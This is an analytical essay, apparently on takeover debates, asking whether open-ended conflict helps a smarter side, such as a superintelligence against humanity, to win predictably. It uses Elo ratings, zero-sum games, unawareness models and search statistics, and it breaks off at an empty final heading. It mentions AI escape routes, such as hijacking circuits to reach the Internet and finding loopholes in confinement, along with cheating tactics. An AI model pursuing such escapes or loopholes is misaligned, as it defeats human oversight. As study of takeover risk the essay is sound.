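# Conflict without fixed rules against a smarter opponent: does an open set of actions make the winner harder or easier to predict?

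## Predicting the winner, and what changes when the rules are not fixed

In many contests an onlooker can predict who will win without being able to predict how. In chess, the standard example, someone who plays a few games a year has no idea what a grandmaster will do on move twelve, but can say with near certainty that the grandmaster will beat a beginner. In wars, business rivalries and political struggles, unlike in chess, nobody has a complete list of what the two sides can do. Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about how this affects predictions. Some expect a much smarter side to win such conflicts even more reliably than it wins at chess, because it can find actions its opponent never considered. Others expect that without fixed rules, accidents and complications will make it hard to be confident about who will win. These writers mostly have in mind a conflict between people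 and a smarter machine, but the same question arises for two human armies.

### Knowing the destination without the turns

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight at each crossing, but he is confident enough that they will reach the airport to rely on the ride to catch his flight. He would make the same prediction if the friend lived in another district and every turn were different.

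Most prediction involves running a model forward from a known starting point. An astronomer predicts next year's position of Mars from the positions of the planets today, and the model also gives every position in between. The passenger can predict where the trip will end without knowing the route or even the starting point. But the passenger does have to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city.

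In the comments on the essay, one reader saw nothing strange in the case, since a thermostat set to 20°C allows the same kind of forecast. Anyone can predict next week's room temperature without being able to predict when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. Another reader gave the example of a pinball, which ends up in the hole at the bottom whatever path it takes, though no intelligence guides it. The best reply to the pinball example was that someone who knew the odds of each bounce could work out the ending from those odds alone, whereas predicting a chess champion's win also requires knowing that he is trying to win.

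A thermostat with a small boiler cannot hold a room at 20°C through a hard enough frost. Any forecast of where a system will end up therefore also assumes that disturbances along the way stay small enough for the system to correct.

In Yudkowsky's chess example, Garry Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player watching the game can only predict the next move by choosing the best one he sees himself, so in a given position he makes the same guess for both men. His belief that Kasparov is the better player changes only his prediction of the final position. He puts more probability on positions that Kasparov has won, and less on draws and wins for Mr. G. This prediction is vague because it covers an enormous number of positions, but a defeat for Kasparov would count against it.

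Chess federations put numbers on such beliefs with the Elo rating, which goes up and down with a player's results. For a player with a rating lead of *d* points, the expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. At 800 points the power of ten is 0.01, so the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. (That is slightly different from a 99% chance of winning: 98 wins and two draws in a hundred games would produce it.) No move appears anywhere in the calculation. Tom Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, gives Kasparov's rating when he lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue as 2795, the highest human rating ever as Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and the rating of the best engines today as above 3600. By the formula, an engine at 3600 would score about 0.98 against Carlsen at his peak.

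The Elo formula becomes less reliable as the rating gap grows. It predicts that a casual player rated 1100 would take about one point from Carlsen in every 28,500 games. But even at much smaller gaps, Carlsen would be most likely to lose because he turned up drunk or ill, and his rating doesn't show how often that happens. So even when the rules are completely fixed, the last fraction of a percent in the odds of winning depends on events outside the game.

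### Chess on a server and chess at a table

Chess on a server is a *closed contest* because both sides know the permitted actions and the software rejects all others. A war is an *open contest*, in which neither side can list every possible action. The *action space* of a contest is the set of everything a side could do in it, including actions nobody has thought of.

A chess game between two people in a room has an open set of actions, even though it looks closed. *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, an article by Yudkowsky on the explanatory website Arbital, lists some of the ways to win. A player can choose a move that is especially likely to fool this opponent, annoy him, or try to make him forget something. He can offer candy or a promise to lose later games. He can drug the opponent, shoot him, or switch pieces while he looks away. He can pay the referees, or tamper with the cameras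 so that the opponent appears to have cheated. A more fanciful option is to force circuits to act as a radio, reach the Internet, and build a smarter agent there. The last and most general option is to get whatever winning was supposed to bring by some entirely different path.

An open set of actions does not obviously favour the better chess player. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, describes how the chess engine Stockfish drives a game to checkmate whatever the human tries, "short of turning Stockfish off". That exception is large. Stockfish is rated some 700 points above any human who ever lived, but it cannot stop someone from turning it off, because it can only choose chess moves. When a contest allows more kinds of action, the advantage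 goes to whoever is better at the whole contest, and Stockfish is skilled only at chess. The claim that openness helps the smarter side is therefore about general ability, and superhuman results in one game are weak evidence for it.

Yudkowsky calls the larger kind of contest a *rich domain*. A domain is rich relative to someone's intelligence if it meets two conditions: its possibilities are too many and too irregular for that person to search out all the best strategies, and its known workings do not allow firm proof that some outcome is impossible. Chess as pure logic meets only the first condition, because nobody can search it fully but anyone can prove that no sequence of moves will give White a seventeenth piece. Yudkowsky orders examples from narrow to rich: tic-tac-toe as pure logic, chess, Go, tic-tac-toe in the real world, the human brain, the Internet and the world at large. Real-world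 tic-tac-toe ranks above Go because the players have bodies and a table.

Caution is part of the reason for treating almost everything as rich. An engineer whose safety depends on confining a smarter agent should assume that the agent will find any loophole that exists. But that assumption doesn't help a forecaster estimate the probability that a usable loophole exists.

### Rules of the game, rules people enforce, laws of nature

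Phrases such as "there are no rules in war" run together three different things.

Some rules define a game. A player who moves a bishop along a file is no longer playing chess, however skilled he is. He can still get the prize or the title with a move that only looks like chess, such as switching the pieces when nobody notices. War has no defining rules of this sort, so a side that takes the capital by an entirely new method has still taken it.

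Laws and customs, by contrast, such as a ban on poisoning an opponent or a truce, bind only as far as people detect and punish breaches or choose to comply. In what follows, *rule-breaking* means acting outside the rules or customs that an opponent relied on. This is different from surprise, though the two are easy to confuse. A chess move that exploits one opponent's habits is legal, but it may be the most surprising item on Yudkowsky's list. Bribery is forbidden but well known.

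Nobody can break the laws of physics in either of these senses. *Resources for Chapter 6*, the web page for the book's chapter "We'd Lose", lists among its topics the objection that even a superintelligence (a mind far beyond the best humans at nearly every mental task) can't break them. The objection is correct, but it settles less than it seems to, because an action can be physically possible long before anyone knows about it. Radio was as compatible with physics in 1500 as in 1900. Its discovery enlarged the known part of the action space without changing the space itself.

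How much remains unknown varies by field. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI* argues that in energy supply, physics is so constraining and so well understood that even a superintelligence would probably build something humans had at least considered, such as fusion plants or superconducting power lines. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize fields that people understand poorly. The two positions are compatible, and together they imply that the set of actions is open to a degree that differs between, for example, running a power grid and persuading a general.

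### Smarter and stronger

Here the *smarter side* is the one better at finding, judging and carrying out actions, whatever resources it holds. The *materially stronger side* is the one with more people, money, weapons or territory, whatever its intelligence. This definition allows the smarter side to lose. If the term meant the side that wins, the smarter side would win by definition and there would be nothing to dispute.

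One commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* proposed a test to distinguish an agent's intelligence from its wealth. If you change the surroundings and leave the agent as it is, only its wealth will change. The commenter also noted that the distinction is less clear when someone's usual cleverness depends on a drug or a food. It is even less clear for an army, whose judgement depends on staff officers, maps and computers that an enemy can destroy.

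Games at odds, in which the better player gives up pieces before the start, show how much material it takes to offset a difference in skill. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, also from the book's supplement, defines Carlsen's superiority partly as the ability to win with fewer resources, and says most people would lose to him even if he began without a rook. The blogger titotal tried this against Stockfish in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*. With a rating of about 1100 and a rook's advantage, titotal took about 20 games to get a draw and about 30 more to get a win. The rook didn't make up for the difference in skill, but with practice it allowed titotal to win one game in about fifty, in a match that would otherwise have been hopeless.

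How large a handicap the smarter side can overcome depends on what it knows about its opponent. A reader of titotal's post pointed to Leela Queen Odds, a chess program that plays without its queen and still does extremely well against strong humans. According to that reader, ordinary engines choose moves as if the opponent will reply perfectly, and so give up most of their attacking chances when they are behind, whereas Leela Queen Odds models good but fallible human replies and chooses moves likely to draw mistakes. Exploiting an opponent's weaknesses, which people associate with open-ended conflict, can therefore matter even when the rules are fixed.

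In an open contest, a side can also use either kind of advantage, intelligence or material strength, to gain the other. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) predicts that a superintelligence would surpass humans in economic, scientific and military capacity, so a side that begins with only intelligence would not remain materially weak. If such a side eventually wins, it is hard to tell how much of the victory is due to the openness of the contest.

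### The two claims

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an open contest widens the smarter side's advantage. They claim that a superintelligence would see every flaw in its own plans that people can see, that its best move may be stronger than the strongest move people have found, and that it would gain most where people understand least. They do not claim to know how it would defeat humanity, just as an amateur does not know how Carlsen will win. On this view, fixed rules protect the weaker side by limiting the options that the better searcher can explore. A December 2025 review of their book in Lawfare lists whether a misaligned AI (one with goals its makers did not intend) would succeed in overthrowing humanity as one of three questions they leave open.

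In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman assume for the sake of argument that a machine far surpasses today's humans in many fields, but they doubt that its superiority would extend to long-range strategy. They argue that conflicts lasting years and involving many actors are loosely chaotic, so beyond some horizon extra intelligence adds little foresight. Chess also has few legal moves and lets a program return to an earlier position and try again, advantages that a machine lacks in the real world. The ability to retry concerns how a machine acquires its skill. Its absence therefore suggests that the machine's lead in an open contest may be small, not that luck will outweigh a large lead.

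Barak and Edelman also give the humans AI systems of their own for short, checkable tasks such as writing code or securing networks. They picture a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing with a firm run entirely by AI. These tools would also narrow the smarter side's lead in a contest with fixed rules, so someone can agree with them about the tools and still think that an open set of actions favours whichever side remains smarter.

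In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that as strategy games become more complex, intelligence often matters less and numbers, positions and resources matter more. His examples are a chess genius who has only a king and pawns, and a superintelligence that starts the computer game StarCraft thirty seconds late. Both are convincing examples of material outweighing intelligence. But they change only the starting position and keep the set of possible moves fixed, so they are not evidence about what happens when that set is open.

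### A yardstick

A small formula helps to keep these claims apart. It is an illustration and not a measurement; nobody has measured the quantities in it for a war. Suppose that the result of a contest is a single number, positive when the smarter side wins. If the two sides could fight the same contest many times, the results would have an average, the *gap*, which is the average advantage of one side over the other. They would also scatter around that average, and the *noise* is the size of the scatter that neither side's ability controls, expressed as a standard deviation. If the scatter follows the bell curve, then

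chance that the smarter side wins = Φ(gap / noise)

Φ(x), read "phi of x", is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its middle. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(2) is about 98%.

| Gap | Noise | Gap / noise | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 84% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 93% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 69% |

The top row represents a closed contest, and the other rows show three things that might happen when it opens up. In the second row, the smarter side's lead and the accidents both double, so its chance of winning stays the same. In the third, the lead grows faster than the accidents, so the smarter side wins more often. In the last, the lead grows by half but the accidents grow faster, so the smarter side wins less often than before. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore be right that openness gives a smarter side more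 to work with, and their opponents can be right that it brings in more accident, but whether the smarter side becomes more likely to win depends on which of the two grows faster.

A clever counter-move by the weaker side counts here as ability, not noise, so it narrows the gap between the sides. An onlooker who did not expect the move may mistake it for luck.

Elo ratings cannot settle the matter, because a rating lead is already the gap in skill divided by noise. Players who are twice as far apart in skill, in a game with twice as much luck, have the same rating lead. Predictions for very large leads also depend on the curve used. Arpad Elo's original version used a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 200 points for each player's performance. It gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.9977 for an 800-point lead, while the formula above gives 0.9901. The weaker player's expected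 score is therefore about four times larger under the formula above. Elo is useful for seeing which way a change pushes the result, but poorly suited to distinguishing an expected score of 99% from one of 99.9%.

### The chance of winning and confidence in the estimate

The table treats the gap and the noise as known. In a real conflict an onlooker has to guess them, and his uncertainty about the guess is separate from the chance itself. Two onlookers might both give the smarter side an 84% chance of winning. One has counted the results of many contests between the same two sides. The other has never seen them, and thinks the smarter side's chance of winning is equally likely to be 100% or 68%, which averages to 84%. They would accept the same bet on the next contest. If the smarter side then loses, the first onlooker barely changes his figure, while the second drops to 68%.

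Overconfident forecasters can become well calibrated if they have a long record to learn from. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* explains the standard way to grade probability forecasts, which uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Someone who said 99% and was wrong gets about two and a half times the penalty of someone who said 84%. Over thousands of chess games, these penalties quickly reveal overconfidence. For a conflict with something much smarter than any human, there are no past games to grade. Better understanding can partly make up for the lack of a record. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* suggests that a forecaster with an exceptional grasp of AI and economics might do better on a question such as whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050.

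*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* offers another basis for confidence, which it calls relative efficiency. Carlsen is efficient relative to an amateur if the amateur cannot predict any flaw in Carlsen's play. When Carlsen makes a move that looks bad, the amateur should doubt his own analysis. So failing to think of a winning plan for a smarter opponent is poor evidence that none exists. But people trust Carlsen's moves this way because of his record, and only at chess. According to the same page, nobody has a worldwide reputation for never doing stupid things in general.

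Opening a contest can therefore make the smarter side more likely to win while making a careful forecaster less confident that it will. Suppose that opening the contest raises the smarter side's chance from 84% to 93%, as in the third row of the table. A forecaster who cannot tell whether that row or the last one applies should average the two and predict 81%, which is lower than the original 84%.

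## What unseen moves do to the value of a game

Mathematicians can calculate exactly how much a new move is worth in very simple conflicts. The simplest are *two-player zero-sum games*, in which one player gains whatever the other loses.

### A guarantee against listed moves

In the game of matching pennies, two players, Row and Column, each secretly choose heads or tails. Row wins 1 from Column if the choices match and pays her 1 if they differ. If Row always plays heads, Column will notice and play tails. If he tosses a coin to decide, he averages 0 whatever she does. He can't guarantee himself more, because she can also toss a coin and hold his average to 0. The *value* of this game is therefore 0.

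Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, trace this idea to Émile Borel and John von Neumann in the 1920s. Both men asked what result a player could be sure of if everything went as badly as possible, and then looked for the way of playing that made this worst case best. The modern definition, as given in *Values of Absorbing Recursive Games Express All Real Algebraic Numbers* (2026), is

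val(M) = max over x of min over y of xᵀMy = min over y of max over x of xᵀMy

Here M is the table of payments to Row, x gives the probabilities with which he chooses each row, and y gives the same for Column's columns. Row's average winnings are xᵀMy. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two sides of the equation are always equal. So a player who uses the best probabilities loses nothing if his opponent learns them, as long as she can't see the result of the random choice before she moves.

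The value is an average advantage, the "gap" in the yardstick above, and it doesn't measure how much single rounds vary. It also depends on a known list of moves, because the "min over y" covers only the columns in the table. Flipping a coin protects Row against Heads and Tails, but it may not protect him against a move he has never heard of. In an open contest neither side can work out the value, because neither has the whole table.

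### What a discovery is worth

A new option never lowers the value of a zero-sum game for the player who gets it, because he can ignore it and keep choosing among his old moves with the same probabilities, which still guarantees him the old value. But if he misjudges what the new move does, he can easily lose by using it. If both sides get new options, the value can go up or down.

Suppose that Row discovers a move X, which pays him 1 against Heads and 0 against Tails. Column later discovers a reply, Y. The full table of payments to Row is:

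| | Heads | Tails | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Tails | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| X | 1 | 0 | −1/2 |

At first neither player knows of Y and only Row knows of X. Column is still tossing her coin, so X earns Row ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ a round on average, while his old moves earn 0.

Then Column learns about X. For Row, X is as good as Heads when Column plays Heads and better when Column plays Tails, so Row no longer needs Heads. Let q be the probability that Column plays Heads. Row now averages −q + (1 − q) = 1 − 2q with Tails and q with X. Column wants to minimize the larger of these, so she makes them equal by setting q = 1/3. Row then averages 1/3 with either move.

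He can also guarantee himself that much. If he plays X with probability p and Tails otherwise, he earns 2p − 1 against Heads and 1 − p against Tails. Both equal 1/3 when p = 2/3. Since each player can enforce 1/3, that is the new value. Of the 1/2 that Row was earning at first, 1/3 came from the move itself and 1/6 came from Column's ignorance of it, so he lost that 1/6 when she caught on.

Now Column discovers Y without Row knowing. Row still plays X two times in three and Tails otherwise, so his average against Y is ⅔ × (−½) + ⅓ × 0 = −1/3 a round, instead of the 1/3 he expected to win. Once he finds out, he can go back to tossing a coin between Heads and Tails, which gives him 0 against all three columns. Column can play Y every time and never lose, so the value is back at 0.

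| State of the contest | Row's average per round |
|---|---|
| Heads and Tails only | 0 |
| Row has X, Column unaware of it | 1/2 |
| Both know of X | 1/3 |
| Column also has Y, Row unaware of it | −1/3 |
| Both know of X and Y | 0 |

The return to exactly 0 depends on the payoffs chosen for Y. If Y gave Row +1/4 against X instead of −1/2, the final value would be 1/5, and Row would keep part of his gain. If Y gave him −1/4 against Heads and Tails and −1/2 against X, the final value would be −1/4, and he would be worse off than before any new move was discovered.

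Y would have been useless to Column at the beginning, because it yields 0 against Heads and Tails and she could already hold Row to 0. It became worth 1/3 to her only when Row found X. X would likewise have been worth nothing to Row if Column had known of Y all along. The value of a new move depends on what other moves the players know, so a list of ingenious moves a smarter side might make is weak evidence about who wins until someone has looked equally hard for replies.

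### Options that hurt their owner

Outside zero-sum games, a player can be better off with fewer options. The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic case for this in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, while reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book on game theory rather than the book itself.

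In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer says he won't pay more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him, because he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he really would walk away. If the seller would rather take $16,000 than keep the house, he has to give in, and the buyer gains by having given up his freedom to pay more.

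The same thing happens in an example from *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025), in which two countries dispute a newly ice-free seaway. In the core game, each country can claim the water by announcing its claim or by sending its navy. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the country choosing the row.

| | Announcement | Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
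| Navy | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

If each country sends its navy with probability 3/13, which makes the other indifferent between its two options, each averages about 1.5. If one country visibly loses the option of just making an announcement, the other does best to back down, since 0 is better than −10, and the first gets 5. If both give up that option at the same moment, they go to war. Schelling saw the same danger in bargaining, where two binding letters that cross in the mail prevent a sale.

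None of this can happen in a zero-sum game, because there is no outcome that both players want to avoid. An onlooker who scores a war +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser is treating it as zero-sum, but the two sides also care about cities and soldiers, so one may concede a war that it could have won.

Schelling thought that intelligence and skill in debate are often handicaps in bargaining. A sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as stubborn as someone who really is stubborn, and a threat of mutual destruction can't deter someone too dim to understand it. But a clever opponent can also undo a commitment. In the house example, the seller could find the third party and pay him a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. The buyer could answer by betting with so many people that buying them all off would cost too much. A commitment works only until someone finds a way out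 of it, and in an open contest neither side can be sure there isn't one.

### Players who do not know all the moves

In 1972 the economist G. L. S. Shackle complained that game theory had removed surprise from the art of war by assuming that every player knows everything that can happen. Game theorists have since built models without that assumption.

One difficulty was describing *unawareness*, which means not having an action in mind, as opposed to thinking it unlikely. Standard models of knowledge start from a single list of possible states of the world. In these models, a person who doesn't know whether something is true knows that she doesn't know, so she already has the question in mind. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2005) replaced the single list with several. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) describes these lists as a hierarchy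 from poorer to richer, with the richest belonging to an all-knowing observer or the model's builder. A rich list might record, for each state, whether it is raining and whether there is a tunnel under the city wall, while a poorer list records only whether it is raining. A general who has never thought of tunnels reasons with the poorer list, and an enemy who has thought of them can work out what the general will do.

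Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, apply the idea to games played move by move. In their opening example, player A can stop the game, which gives each player 1, or pass the turn to B, who has two moves. The first gives A nothing and B 2. The second gives A more than stopping would, and B at least 2. If A knows both moves, A can safely pass. If A has never thought of the second, A expects to get nothing by passing and stops instead. B then gets 1 instead of at least 2, so secrecy hurts B here, although it was an advantage in matching pennies.

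The usual solution of a game is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of plans in which each player's plan is the best reply to the others' plans. But a player can't reply to a plan they can't imagine. Halpern and Rêgo therefore define a separate game for each view of the situation that some player might hold, plus one for the modeller, who sees everything. They look for plans that are best replies within each view and prove that such a set of plans always exists.

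Players may also suspect that they are unaware of some possible moves. Halpern and Rêgo represent this with "virtual moves". A player who thinks her enemy has some unknown weapon adds an unspecified move for him to her model of the game and guesses how things would stand after it, much as a chess program looks a set number of moves ahead and then estimates who is better placed. They note that this suspicion may encourage a side to offer peace.

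But suspecting an unseen move helps only if the guess about it is roughly right. Suppose Column suspects, before she has seen X, that Row has a third move. If she guesses its payoffs correctly, she plays Heads one time in three and limits Row to 1/3 a round. If she gets them backwards, and expects the move to earn Row 0 against Heads and 1 against Tails, her best defence is to play Heads two times in three. X then earns Row 2/3 a round, more than the 1/2 it earned when she suspected nothing.

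### Discovery through play

Using a secret move usually reveals it. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, distinguishes learning, which rules out possibilities, from discovery, which adds possibilities a player had never considered. In his first example, an employer can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent. She knows of two things the agent might do, and delegating looks better to her in either case. The agent also has a third option she doesn't know about, which gives him a payoff of 10 and her nothing. She delegates, he uses it, and next time she does the job herself. Schipper calls the original game "self-destroying" because sensible play changes one player's understanding of which moves are possible.

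Repeated play doesn't always reveal every move. In a second version, the employer also has a move that the agent doesn't know about, one that leads to the best outcome for both of them. After being cheated once, she stops delegating. The agent never sees her move, she has no way to tell him about it, and they stay in this worse arrangement permanently. Two rivals can therefore have a long, stable record against each other while each still has moves the other has never seen, so the record may not show what would happen if one of them played differently.

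Schipper proves that in any finite game, sensible play can lead to a point where nobody discovers anything more. But players in his model discover new moves by seeing them used, and the modeler fixes the complete list at the start. He also assumes that players care only about the current round, which excludes a side that keeps a move secret for years until it matters most. The result therefore gives little reason to expect discovery to stop in an arms race, where both sides keep inventing new moves.

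### Changing one's mind after a discovery

A forecaster who learns of a new move also has to revise his other beliefs. When evidence rules out a possibility, ordinary Bayesian updating sets its probability to zero and raises the probabilities of the remaining possibilities in proportion. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) reverse this process for discoveries. A new possibility takes probability from the old ones in proportion, so the ratios among the old ones stay the same. In the notation of *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019), π₁(E)/π₁(F) = π₀(E)/π₀(F), where π₀ and π₁ are the probabilities before and after the discovery, and E and F are any two events the forecaster already had in mind.

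Suppose a general assigns a probability of 60% to a frontal assault, 30% to a siege and 10% to a withdrawal. He then learns that tunnelling is possible and assigns it 20%. The other three shrink to 48%, 24% and 8%, so the assault is still twice as likely as the siege. The rule preserves these ratios but doesn't determine how likely tunnelling should be.

Karni and Vierø distinguish discovering new actions from discovering new consequences. The first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team produced in December 1942, was a new way to get explosions and electricity, both already familiar. Columbus, by contrast, set out for India by a new route and came upon a continent he couldn't have listed among the possible results. The two kinds of discovery expand the list of possibilities at different rates. Karni and Vierø define a state of the world as a complete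 statement of what each action would lead to, so two actions with two possible consequences give 2 × 2 = 4 states. Adding a third action splits each state in two, which makes 8. Adding a third consequence instead gives 3 × 3 = 9 states, five of them new.

People can also discover a link between things they already knew. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The bowls of water and the fever were both familiar, but nobody had thought that one helped spread the other.

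Keeping the old ratios fixed is too simple for most conflicts. *Unforeseen Evidence* allows for discoveries that also carry ordinary information. A general who finds a half-dug tunnel learns that tunnelling is possible, but he also learns something about what this enemy prefers, so a frontal assault may no longer be twice as likely as a siege. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) adds that a discovery can teach someone about his own unawareness. If the tunnel came as a complete surprise, the general has reason to think he has missed other things too.

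### Forecasting moves that nobody can describe

A forecaster can't give a probability to a particular move that he has never thought of, but he can give one to the event that something new will turn up. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies a rule for doing this that statisticians developed for problems such as the discovery of new species. After T observations, of which K were of something never seen before,

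chance that the next one is new = (αK + θ) / (T + θ)

The number θ reflects how much novelty the forecaster expected at the start, and α reflects how strongly past novelty makes him expect more. Suppose he has studied twenty campaigns and found five different winning methods. With α = 0.5 and θ = 1, the chance that the next campaign brings a new method is 3.5/21, about 17%. If he had found ten methods, it would be 6/21, about 29%. With α = 0, the chance is 1/21, about 5%, in both cases, because he ignores how often novelty has appeared. Schipper shows how to work out a person's α and θ from the bets he is willing to take, but those bets still depend on his judgement.

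This rule is better suited to botany than to war, because it assumes that only the pattern of repeats and novelties matters, not their order. That is reasonable if each observation comes about in the same way. The assumption fails if an enemy deliberately looks for something his opponent has never seen, or if he is much smarter than any enemy in the record. The rule also leaves out who will use the new method and how much damage it will do. Karni and Vierø (2016) model a person who assigns both a probability and a desirability to consequences that he can't describe and that may not exist. Their model can explain why someone would pay to keep troops in reserve against no particular threat, but it can't determine how many.

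All these models also assume that a player who sees a new move understands it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes cases in which the player wouldn't. Someone in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house could have understood a plan to run river water over its surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because he didn't know the facts that make it work. Yudkowsky calls an agent with plans like the air conditioner *strongly uncontainable*. The equivalent in matching pennies is that Column sees she is losing money but can't work out why. If she keeps tossing her coin, Row continues to earn 1/2 instead of dropping to 1/3. She also has little chance of finding Y, since she doesn't know what it would have to beat.

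According to the same page, an agent can be unpredictable without being more capable, because it searches among options that people find hard to handle. So a series of baffling moves doesn't show that the player making them is ahead.

A forecaster most needs an estimate of how likely each side is to find its moves, which the models take as given. Suppose Row finds X before the game starts with probability p. If he does, Column finds Y with probability r, and each player learns of the other's discovery. Row's average is then p(1 − r)/3. If Row finds X nine times in ten and Column finds the reply nine times in ten, Row averages 0.03 a round. If Row finds X only half the time but Column finds the reply only one time in five, Row averages 0.13, more than four times as much. A strong searcher facing a nearly equal one can therefore gain less from an open set of moves than a mediocre searcher facing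 a poor one.

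## Why a larger set of options can favour the better searcher

A side's chance of finding a strong move depends on how many options it can examine and how well it can judge them. Even a poor searcher can examine every option on a short list, but on a long list the better searcher sees options that its opponent never reaches.

### Domains that people understand poorly

In "We'd Lose", the sixth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the less one side understands a domain, the more a smarter opponent can do there that the first side did not know the laws of nature allowed. People who know little about a field overlook more of what is possible in it, and a smarter opponent can find some of what they missed.

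This argument requires the opponent to understand the domain better than people do, which people's ignorance doesn't guarantee. For example, nobody can forecast the weather over a battlefield two months ahead. If no mind could, the smarter side is as ignorant as people are and gains no advantage. The argument is strongest for fields that contain regularities people have missed.

The air conditioner is an example of strong uncontainability, the extreme case. A medieval householder with a perfect blueprint for an air conditioner would still have had no reason to build it, because he didn't know how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature, or that electricity can drive a compressor.

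One reason Yudkowsky expects such plans is that some domains are rich and only partly known. Human psychology is complicated, and the ways people have already found to exploit it often seemed very surprising, so others probably remain. He also argues that people in the 10th century could not have anticipated the 20th century's solutions, although both groups were the same species, and that it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the true laws of the universe. But people in the 20th century had the results of hundreds of years of experiments by a great many others. The comparison shows that better knowledge can produce unrecognisable plans, but not how fast a single very intelligent agent could acquire that knowledge.

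By contrast, Yudkowsky also lists domains that people seem to know thoroughly. Even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, because people have measured the rules of chemistry precisely and know the deeper physics behind them. But physicists have turned tiny amounts of lead into gold in particle accelerators, so knowing a domain well can rule out one method without ruling out every way to get the same result.

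His other counterargument starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of other civilisations among so many stars. Faster-than-light travel would make that absence even harder to explain, so the absence is weak evidence that no undiscovered physics allows it. This may limit what the most advanced civilisation could do, but it has no bearing on whether there are unknown ways to persuade a general.

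### What a longer search is worth

In tic-tac-toe, a longer search gives no advantage against a person who knows the basic strategies, because there are no better moves to find. Only 5,478 positions can arise in play, and, as Arbital points out, even a perfect player can only draw against such a person.

For larger contests, a simple model shows what extra search can add. Suppose that options differ in value, and that each side looks at some number of them at random and uses the best. (A skilled searcher doesn't look at random, but going straight to the promising options has much the same effect as looking at more of them.) The average value of the best option then depends on how many the side examines and on how the values are distributed:

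| Options examined | Even spread from 0 to 1 | Bell curve | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.54 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 3.24 | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 4.86 | 1,772 |

The columns use different units, so figures can be compared only within a column. The even spread has a fixed maximum, as an engine's efficiency does. Figures in the bell-curve column are standard deviations above the average option. The last column uses a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, in which the share of options worth more than x is 1/x², so one option in a hundred is worth more than 10 and one in ten thousand more than 100.

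If the options' values are spread evenly, a side that examines ten options already gets close to the maximum. If the values follow a bell curve, going from 10 options to 1,000 improves the best find by an average of 1.70 standard deviations, and going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 adds only 1.62 more. With a heavy tail, the best of *n* options averages about √(πn), so examining a hundred times as many options makes the best find about ten times as valuable. Most of the value then lies in a few extraordinary options, which a side that stops early will probably miss.

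The shape of the tail affects how much better the better option is, but not who finds it. If one side examines 10 options and the other examines a separate 1,000, the best of all 1,010 is equally likely to be any of them, so the side with 1,000 has it about 99% of the time in every column. The distribution still matters because accidents also affect the result, and they can more easily cancel a small advantage in planning. On the bell curve, a gap of 1.70 with noise of 2 gives the better searcher a Φ(0.85), or 80%, chance of winning.

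Adding options to a contest widens the gap between the two sides only up to a point. Suppose again that one side can examine 10 options and the other 1,000, and that the options' values follow a bell curve. With only 10 options, both sides examine all of them and the gap is zero. With 1,000 options, the gap is 1.70 standard deviations. With a million it is still 1.70, because neither side can examine more than before. The gap would widen further only if the new options varied more in value than the old ones, and it would double if they varied twice as much.

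This weakens an argument that one commenter made about titotal's chess experiment. The commenter reasoned that intelligence matters more in games with more possible actions and situations, and that the physical world has vastly more of both than chess. They compared human ability in real life to that of a four-year-old who is playing a third game of chess and keeps forgetting half the rules. But a larger action space favours the smarter side only if that side can search much of the extra space and there is something valuable in it. Nobody has measured how the values of possible actions in a war are distributed, so nobody knows which column of the table a war resembles.

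### When the best-looking option is a mistake

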